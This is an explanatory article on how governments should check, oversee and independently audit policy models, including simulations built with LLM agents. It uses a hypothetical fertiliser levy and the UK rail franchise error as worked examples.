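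The review also recommends that analysts should be able to say no, for example when officials rely on a result more than the model justifies. Many of the people consulted thought lack of time was the biggest obstacle to good checking. If a deadline makes proper checks impossible, the department should admit this openly, although a minister could still go ahead with an unchecked number.

Departments were slow to publish information about their models. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers, nine years after the Macpherson review. Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. In a sample of 75 models, 45 had no publicly available information.

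### Four roles in the AQuA Book

The review also led to a government handbook on checking analysis, first published in 2015. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), divides the work between four roles. *How we wrote the AQuA book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025) lists black box models among the handbook's new subjects.

| Role | Usual duties | Extra guidance for a black box model |
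|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets the question, agrees the approach, accepts the result and respects its limits | Discusses with the analyst whether such a model is suitable at all |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the work, and checks it | Assesses the data, including any behind a pretrained model; keeps some data back for a final test; considers automatic checks for unexpected behaviour |
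| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's checks, adds others, and reports on the work to the approver | None specific to this role |
| Approver | Scrutinises the work of the analyst and assurer, and signs it off | Signs off that the risks and ethical issues have been addressed |

One person may hold several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people, because someone who wrongly believes that a model's results are in cash terms will probably still believe it when checking the work.

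Separating those two roles doesn't make the whole process independent. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for government analysts, notes that the approver usually leads the analyst's team. An approver who has promised ministers a result by a certain date may not welcome doubts that an assurer raises just before it. For a major policy, an approver from outside the team would be safer.

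### Matching the checks to the risk

The Government Analysis Function requires some independent checking of all analysis. The amount depends on how serious and how likely analysts judge an error to be. The checks mainly make errors less likely, because an error's seriousness depends on the decision and analysts can seldom reduce it. New methods, complicated models and old models put to new uses need more checking. So does an analysis that is the main basis for a decision.

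On a simple, low-risk task, the analyst's own tests and a colleague's review may be enough. For a complex, high-risk task, a department might pay for an external audit. If the risk remains high after the checks, the department should consider abandoning the analysis. If it can't do without the analysis, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. Analysis of the fertiliser levy would probably need checks near the upper end of this range, because the levy would affect thousands of farms and the analysis relies on a chain of linked models.

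Separate guidance covers urgent work, when the need for an answer may outweigh the risk of a poor one. The start of the Covid-19 pandemic showed that some exception of this kind is unavoidable. But policymakers often leave decisions until the night before an announcement, and a department that regularly makes its own work urgent in this way could use the exception to avoid most of the checks.

The guidance also describes an assumptions log. For each assumption, the log should include its effect on the result, its reliability, when and why someone made it, who that person was, and who signed it off. An invented entry for the levy might read:

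> No trial of a levy exists, so in March the lead analyst assumed that each 1 per cent rise in price cuts fertiliser use by 0.4 per cent. Varying this figure from 0.2 to 0.6 changes the estimate from 120 to 360 jobs lost. The assumption's reliability is moderate because past prices never rose this much through a tax. The head of farm policy signed off the assumption.

A reviewer can read an entry like this in less than a minute and knows whom to ask about it. In the rail case, a log that listed both elasticities, 1.4 and 1.8, would have made the conflict much easier to notice. But a log contains only the assumptions that somebody recognised they were making, so it probably would not have included the assumption that the results were in cash.

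Even good procedures miss errors. The Department for Education's checks failed to detect its own mistake in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25. The department later published an independent review of what went wrong, which at least lets others learn from it.

### What changes with a black box

The AQuA Book treats most AI as a black box, along with commercial software whose owner keeps the code secret. A department that buys a model from a contractor remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements.

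Reviewers can't check a black-box model line by line, so more depends on the design and on experts' judgement of the results. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to decide at the design stage what they want to predict, how they will test it, and what would trigger retraining. During the analysis, they should check that the automatic tests themselves work. After delivery, the department may need to report regularly to the commissioner on the model's "health", because a model trained on old data can become less accurate as conditions change.

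The guidance suggests comparing a generative model's output with known correct answers. This is sensible advice for a tool that predicts, say, how many people will claim a benefit next month, but it is harder to follow for a policy simulation. No correct answers are known for an untried levy, so analysts can test only some of the separate links in the model.

The lack of specific guidance for the assurer is a more practical weakness. An economist who could find a wrong elasticity in a spreadsheet may not know how to test whether a simulated farmer's choices depend on bullet points in the prompt. The general guidance does tell assurers to consider whether they are qualified to check a method that changes during the project. A department that uses LLM agents should ask whether its assurer is qualified before the work begins, and bring in a second assurer if not.

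### Do people correct a computer's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when there is good reason not to. The opposite mistake is to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

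Officials don't seem to be especially deferential to computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm had played a part, so the participants may have been unusually wary. The result also doesn't show that officials oversee either source well, because they could be equally ready to accept a wrong number from an economist and from a program.

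More encouraging evidence comes from a US child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault gave staff incorrect risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These staff could compare the score with other information about each family, but a minister who reads that the levy will eliminate 240 jobs has nothing to compare that figure with unless somebody provides it.

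Generative AI adds fluent explanations to model-based advice. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations can make people follow advice more often without making them more accurate. None of these studies tested ministers or officials reviewing a policy simulation, so they can't show how often such reviewers would catch an error.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the people assigned to supervise.

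Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

His argument applies most clearly to officials who process many individual cases and have a few minutes for each. A team reviewing one national levy has weeks and can call in specialists, so it may do better. But his point about false legitimacy fits the rail case well. The minister's briefing listed approvals from two committees, and each made the recommendation look more secure even though no one had found the error in the model.

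Green's alternative also relies on human reviewers, who can fail too. The strongest part of his proposal is the demand for evidence, some of which a ministry could collect itself. The UK's energy department already runs training sessions in which analysts examine a sabotaged model. If a ministry planted ten errors in a copy of the levy model and its reviewers found six, it would have a rough measure of how good its oversight was.

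It could also use the result to decide how many reviewers it needs. If each has a 40 per cent chance of missing an error and they work independently, two will both miss it 16 per cent of the time, and four will all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the chance that both miss it stays at 40 per cent. The rail committees were closer to the second case, because all but one of the members of the board overseeing the rail programme also belonged to, or attended, one of the two committees that reviewed the contract.

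### A test of real oversight

The evidence suggests five things that a reviewer must be able to do before a ministry can claim that a person oversees its model.

- **See the assumptions.** The reviewer of the levy should be able to find out, without relying on the analyst's memory, whether the income effect already includes farmers' higher bills. In the rail case, the words "2010 prices" beside the loan figures might have been enough.
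- **Rerun the model.** After the cancellation, Laidlaw's consultants tested the effect of the higher elasticity, which a reviewer could have done in June. For the levy, a reviewer who can rerun the model can repeat the reversal test.
- **Consult a rival estimate.** This could be another model, a short calculation or an estimate from an opponent of the policy. Virgin had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its consultants were right to question whether the extra capital would make a risky bid safe.
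- **Delay the decision.** On 31 July 2012 one of the rail committees did ask for more information, and it got two days. The existing contract expired in December and the department had no plan for a further delay. Ministers considering the levy should know in advance what will happen if the model isn't ready, such as a budget without the levy.
- **Record dissent.** Rail officials told the inquiry that they felt inhibited about raising serious risks, and some thought that their seniors didn't want to hear about them. The AQuA Book describes logs for assumptions, decisions and data, but none for disagreements. A ministry could add one and attach any unresolved objection to the advice that ministers see.

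A reviewer who can do all five may still approve a bad model, through haste or misplaced trust. But the ministry shouldn't count a reviewer's signature as evidence that the model is sound unless the reviewer can do all five. Outside reviewers can ask broader questions, such as whose interests the model serves.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

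These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list includes tools that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, and tools that assess applicants for jobs or asylum. It doesn't include simulating the effects of a policy on a whole population. On a plain reading, Article 14 would therefore not apply to the levy model, even if LLM agents simulated every farmer. A model whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, like the levy's chain from price to jobs, would probably not count as AI under the Act.

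Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. If a ministry simulated household incomes and then used the same software to decide which families qualify for support, the second use could be high-risk. The law therefore protects a person from a faulty decision about her own benefits more directly than it protects the many people whose benefits ministers might cut because of a faulty estimate.

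Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is similarly limited to systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about particular people or businesses. It sorts these systems into four levels of impact, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. A simulation of a proposed tax makes no decision about a particular person or business, so the directive doesn't cover it.

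The UK's AQuA Book covers AI-assisted policy simulations because it applies to all government analysis, but it is guidance, not legislation. It also allows departments to leave a model off their public registers if the policy is still under development. There can be good reasons for this, such as preventing farmers from stockpiling fertiliser before a levy starts. But the public may then not learn that a model exists until after ministers have used it to make their decision.

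## Independent audit of a policy simulation

People in one department can fill all four of the AQuA Book's roles. In case studies across four UK departments, the National Audit Office found that the analyst who reviewed a model was usually in the same team as the one who built it. Its audit of one department's accounts for 2020–21 found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified.

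An outside auditor doesn't depend on the department for promotion and can publish findings that are unwelcome to ministers. The auditor can also question the task itself. An internal reviewer given the levy model will probably just check it, but an auditor can ask why it has no measure of food prices. A second check by the same team is useful but doesn't replace an outside audit. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026), which presents a benchmark for policy simulations, reports an internal second check of 32 cases and states that this is not independent review.

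The most thorough way to audit a model is to rebuild it. The National Audit Office's *What makes a super model?* describes how the office's staff did this for a microsimulation of North Sea oil and gas activity that the UK tax authority uses to estimate revenue. They wrote their own version in another programming language, ran it separately and investigated every discrepancy. They also ran it thousands of times with several inputs changing at once, which the builders of many government models don't do.

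### The seven rules of sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing examines a model's assumptions, framing and purpose, and the interests behind it, as well as its numbers. Saltelli and colleagues set out seven rules for it in 2012. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) turned these rules into questions and applied them to six cases.

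The first rule is to check for a rhetorical use of mathematics, such as a model that is larger than the question needs or that the ministry is using outside its range. The best evidence is a comparison with a simpler method. Lo Piano and colleagues report that a regression with one predictor, the area under irrigation, closely approximates the results of large global models of irrigation water. If the ministry simulated 1,000 farmers with LLM agents, an auditor would want to know whether the simulation gave a different answer from a calculation with three multiplications.

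The auditors next look for the modellers' assumptions, including any that were never written down. The assumptions log and the code reveal some of them, and people from outside the team can identify more. At a workshop on the cost of a possible nuclear accident in Belgium, participants identified 30 assumptions. They picked out the six most critical steps in the calculation and judged most of them questionable.

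The third rule, on "garbage in, garbage out", is to check whether anyone has narrowed the uncertainty in the inputs to make the result look firm, or widened it to make the evidence look useless. The auditor needs a source for each range and should ask what the modellers rejected. A narrow range can also be an honest mistake. The modellers of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store treated fissured rock as uniform and assumed that water seeped down at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers later found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year.

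Under the fourth rule, modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do. The date of their sensitivity analysis shows whether they did. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give the example of Nicholas Stern, who responded with what they consider a weak sensitivity analysis, and only after critics had contested his review of the costs of climate change.

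The fifth rule is transparency, which means that an outsider can obtain, understand and run the model. The only convincing evidence of this is that an outsider has done so. The European JANPA project studied childhood obesity policies with a privately owned model that outsiders could not examine. Publishing the code may not be enough either. The code for global water models, for example, rarely has explanatory comments or a manual.

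Under the sixth rule, "do the right sums", the auditor checks whether the model answers the question that matters and includes the people who would lose from the policy. The auditor can compare the model's measures with what those people say they care about. A levy model that left out rural jobs could follow the other six rules and still fail this one.

Finally, the auditor checks the design of the runs to see whether the analysts varied all the uncertain inputs together. Saltelli and colleagues recommend a single analysis of the result that the policy depends on, covering the whole chain to capture interactions between the links.

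### From claim to finding: farmland in 2050

One of the six cases is a 2016 scenario that Bahadur KC and colleagues wrote as an imagined United Nations report from the 2050s. They claimed that the world would feed 10 billion people a healthier diet on 438 million hectares less farmland than in 2015.

The audit's simplest finding is that the claimed saving is stated too precisely. It has three significant digits, but estimates of the land in use today are uncertain by about 20 per cent, or 1,000 million hectares. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because an error that affects both years equally would cancel out of the difference between them, but the third digit is still unjustified.

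The auditors also found that the scenario assumes yields will grow by about 1 per cent a year until 2050, although each further gain tends to be harder to achieve. That growth would make yields only about 1.4 times as high after 35 years. The claimed saving is about 9 per cent of the world's 4.9 billion hectares of farmland, so output would be about 1.3 times today's, for a population 1.35 times as large. Food per person would therefore fall slightly, so the claim depends on people changing what they eat. The auditors doubted that the proposed policies, such as food education and taxes on unhealthy food, would achieve this worldwide.

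The model was available only on request, which the auditors counted as a failure of transparency. But they worked from the published text and did not ask for the calculations behind it, so they could show that the figure lacked support but could not calculate a better one.

Finally, *Doing the Sum Right or the Right Sums?* objects that the scenario arbitrarily treats food security as a problem of unhealthy production and too much farmland. Lo Piano and colleagues say this turns a political problem, the unequal power of rich and poor countries in the food trade, into a technical one. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use the scenario as a plan to end hunger. However, another auditor could accept every technical finding and still think diet and land use were reasonable subjects for a study.

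### Government auditors and banks

The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) is a working manual that covers eight areas: risk, controls, the choice of methods, their application, data, assumptions, uncertainty and the use of results. Reviewers adjust the depth of the review to the risk. They should establish how large an error is acceptable for the decision, why the analysts rejected other methods, and whether users picked assumptions to get the result they wanted. One good test is whether the reviewer can draw a simple picture of the model.

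The framework includes checks on units and on how officials use the output, so a reviewer who followed it would have had a good chance of catching the rail model's error. It gives less guidance on whose problem a model addresses. Its methods for finding the most important assumptions are also weak, because they vary each assumption separately, by 1 per cent or across its range, although the part on uncertainty recommends Monte Carlo simulation.

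Banks have a longer tradition of independent model validation. In the United States, the main guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. People still cite it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. Validators examine the model's design, compare its results with outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Internal auditors generally check whether the validators are doing this work properly rather than repeating it.

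SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a bank's neural-network emulator but not its LLM agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another US bank regulator, said the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The new guidance is also more flexible about where validators sit in the organisation, according to the *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Ministries shouldn't copy this flexibility, given what the National Audit Office found about reviewers in the modeller's own team. They also can't compare results with outcomes as readily as a bank can, because a bank soon learns which borrowers have defaulted.

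### What an auditor needs when the model includes AI

To repeat a run of a conventional model, an auditor needs the code, the data, the parameters and the random seed. LLM agents require a much longer record:

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the language model, its provider and the date | One product name can cover several versions |
| Full prompts, including standing instructions and memory | A change of format can change the agents' choices |
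| Random seeds and settings for the model's randomness | They help to separate chance from the effect of the policy |
| Numerical settings and hardware | They can change results even when the model stays the same |
| Every tool call and what it returned | A web search may give different results next week |
| Raw replies, and the code that turned them into numbers | A program can misread a reply |

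The numerical settings include how precisely the computer stores numbers, and few people would think to record them. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether these settings affect fairness audits. On diabetes data, one group of changes to the settings altered no verdicts. Another altered eight when the decision cutoff stayed fixed, and six when the number of people selected stayed fixed.

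Many ministries would use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. If the provider changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the simulation exactly. Saving every request and reply partly solves this. The levy simulation with 1,000 farmers takes 600,000 requests, and at 5,000 characters each, the record would fill only about 3 gigabytes. From that record, an auditor could recalculate the total fall in fertiliser use and check how the program read each reply. But the auditor couldn't test how the simulated farmers would respond to a lower levy, because that requires new replies. For a major decision, the ministry should also run the simulation on a model it can download and keep.

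Training data are harder to audit. If the developer won't disclose them, an auditor can only estimate whether the model had already seen the test material. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes comparing a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on fresh versions of them. Prior exposure may not explain the whole gap, so the auditor also measures the gap on unpublished control questions. The auditor then has to assume that the part of the gap not caused by prior exposure differs between the two sets of questions by at most some amount, ρ.

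Suppose the gap is 12 to 16 percentage points on the published questions and 1 to 3 points on the controls. If ρ is 2, the effect of exposure is between 12 − 3 − 2 = 7 points and 16 − 1 + 2 = 17 points. If ρ is 10, the range is −1 to 25 points, which includes zero. The data don't determine ρ, so the audit should report a range for each value.

### How much access is enough

Suppliers may also keep their code, data or methods confidential. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not receive these from a supplier, but still expects them to understand the product's design, validate it and monitor its results. What an auditor can conclude depends on the access available:

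| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Faulty arithmetic, missing measures, unsupported digits | Whether the program does what the report describes |
| Past predictions and outcomes | How often the stated ranges were right | Why they missed, and the effect of an untried policy |
| Permission to run the model | Which inputs matter and what reverses the advice | Why the model responds as it does |
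| Code, data and run records | Where each number came from and whether the result is reproducible | Whether the assumptions hold in the real world |
| The language model's internal parameters | How concepts inside the model affect its answers | What it learned from, unless the developer discloses the data |

Audits of most policy simulations should require the fourth level. For example, an outsider could reproduce CovidSim's main results because its code had been released. The third level is also valuable for simulations with LLM agents, because the tests in the TRAILS checklist require only permission to change the design and the prompts.

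The last level allows a newer kind of test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extends sensitivity auditing to language models by adjusting the model's internals directly instead of relying only on changes to the prompt. An auditor might strengthen the model's internal representation of "small farm" and see how much the simulated farmers' choices change. Auditors can't do this with a hosted model if the provider keeps its internals closed.

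A confidentiality agreement can let an auditor inspect a supplier's code and publish the findings without publishing the code. The ministry needs to put these terms in the purchase contract, since it has little bargaining power afterwards. If the auditor can't examine a part that matters, they should report it as unverified, because "no errors found" would be misleading.

### Cost, misuse and the auditor's own assumptions

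Full audits can take a lot of time and computing. In *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026), a sensitivity test of an agent-based model at only 40 points took almost 11.5 hours of computing. Testing the simulation of 1,000 LLM farmers at 40 points would take 24 million requests. But many serious errors can be found quickly. An auditor could have checked in an afternoon whether the rail model's results were in 2010 prices. It makes sense to begin with checks like that and save full rebuilds for models behind large decisions. A rebuild can also save time later. The National Audit Office's rebuilt oil and gas model now automates checks that used to take its analysts longer.

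The risk of misuse is more troubling. Saltelli and colleagues recount how US companies fought stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal, by exaggerating the uncertainty in the evidence. Critics of proposed federal rules on risk assessment likewise suspected that the rules were meant to slow regulators down in the name of transparency. Lo Piano and colleagues reply that every party to a dispute can use sensitivity auditing, so each has to engage with the others' evidence. This seems optimistic, because a wealthy industry can pay for far more auditing than its opponents.

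Better safeguards would be a fixed deadline, the same tests for any rival estimate, and a rule that critics must show how much an alleged error changes the result. Critics of the *Nature* study on climate damage did this when they removed Uzbekistan from its data. Governments should also decide whether to audit a model before anyone knows its results, based on the size of the decision it informs. Saltelli and colleagues observe that people rarely reproduce a model unless it is already controversial, so errors in convenient models go uncorrected.

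Auditors have assumptions too, as the framing dispute in the food case shows. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity auditing can address the wrong question. The six cases draw largely on their own earlier critiques and collaborations, so they show what the method can find when its developers use it, but not whether two separate auditors would agree. An auditor should therefore publish the assumptions behind the audit, separate factual errors from disagreements about values, and print the modellers' reply in the same report.

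### An audit from start to finish

For a decision as large as the levy, an audit could follow these steps:

1. The auditor and the ministry agree in writing on the decision, the exact claim, the size of error that would change the advice, and the auditor's access.
2. The auditor asks people who could gain or lose what the model should measure, and notes what it leaves out.
3. The ministry freezes one version of the code, data and AI records, and the auditor tries to reproduce the main result from it.
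4. The auditor traces every influential number to its source, checks the units and the links between models, and looks for unstated assumptions.
5. Someone who hasn't seen the code builds a simplified version.
6. The auditor varies all the uncertain inputs and the main structural choices together, searches for combinations that reverse the advice, and then changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the format of a prompt.
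7. The auditor compares each link with real events as far as the data allow.
8. The auditor compares the briefing for ministers with the model's results.
9. The auditor publishes the findings and the ministry's reply.

Defining what counts as a serious error has to come first because an auditor who does this after seeing the results could pass or fail almost any model. Reproducing the results comes early because further tests of them mean little if nobody can obtain them again.

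Most findings call for a correction, such as removing a decimal or adding a range. A wide range is no reason to discard a result, provided ministers see it. But the ministry should stop using a result if any of these is true:

- The auditor can't reproduce it, after allowing for chance, and nobody can explain the difference.
- Correcting an error changes the advice.
- The advice changes with a detail that should be irrelevant.
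- The ministry is using the model for a purpose, or over a range of inputs, for which nobody has shown it to be suitable.
- The advice depends on a part that the auditor can't examine, and no independent estimate is available.

The levy model could fail at step 4. Its income effect comes from field trials, so it leaves out the levy payments. If farmers' fertiliser bills equal 20 per cent of their income (another invented figure), then after cutting their use by 8 per cent, they would pay a levy worth about 3.7 per cent of their income and save 1.6 per cent by buying less. Adding the 2.4 per cent from lost harvests gives a total income loss of about 4.5 per cent, equivalent to 448 lost jobs.

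That is above the ministers' limit of 400 jobs, although every multiplication in the original estimate was correct. The ministry should withdraw the figure of 240, but it needn't abandon the levy. It could model a lower rate, or a version that returns the revenue to farmers, and ask the auditor to check the new calculation.
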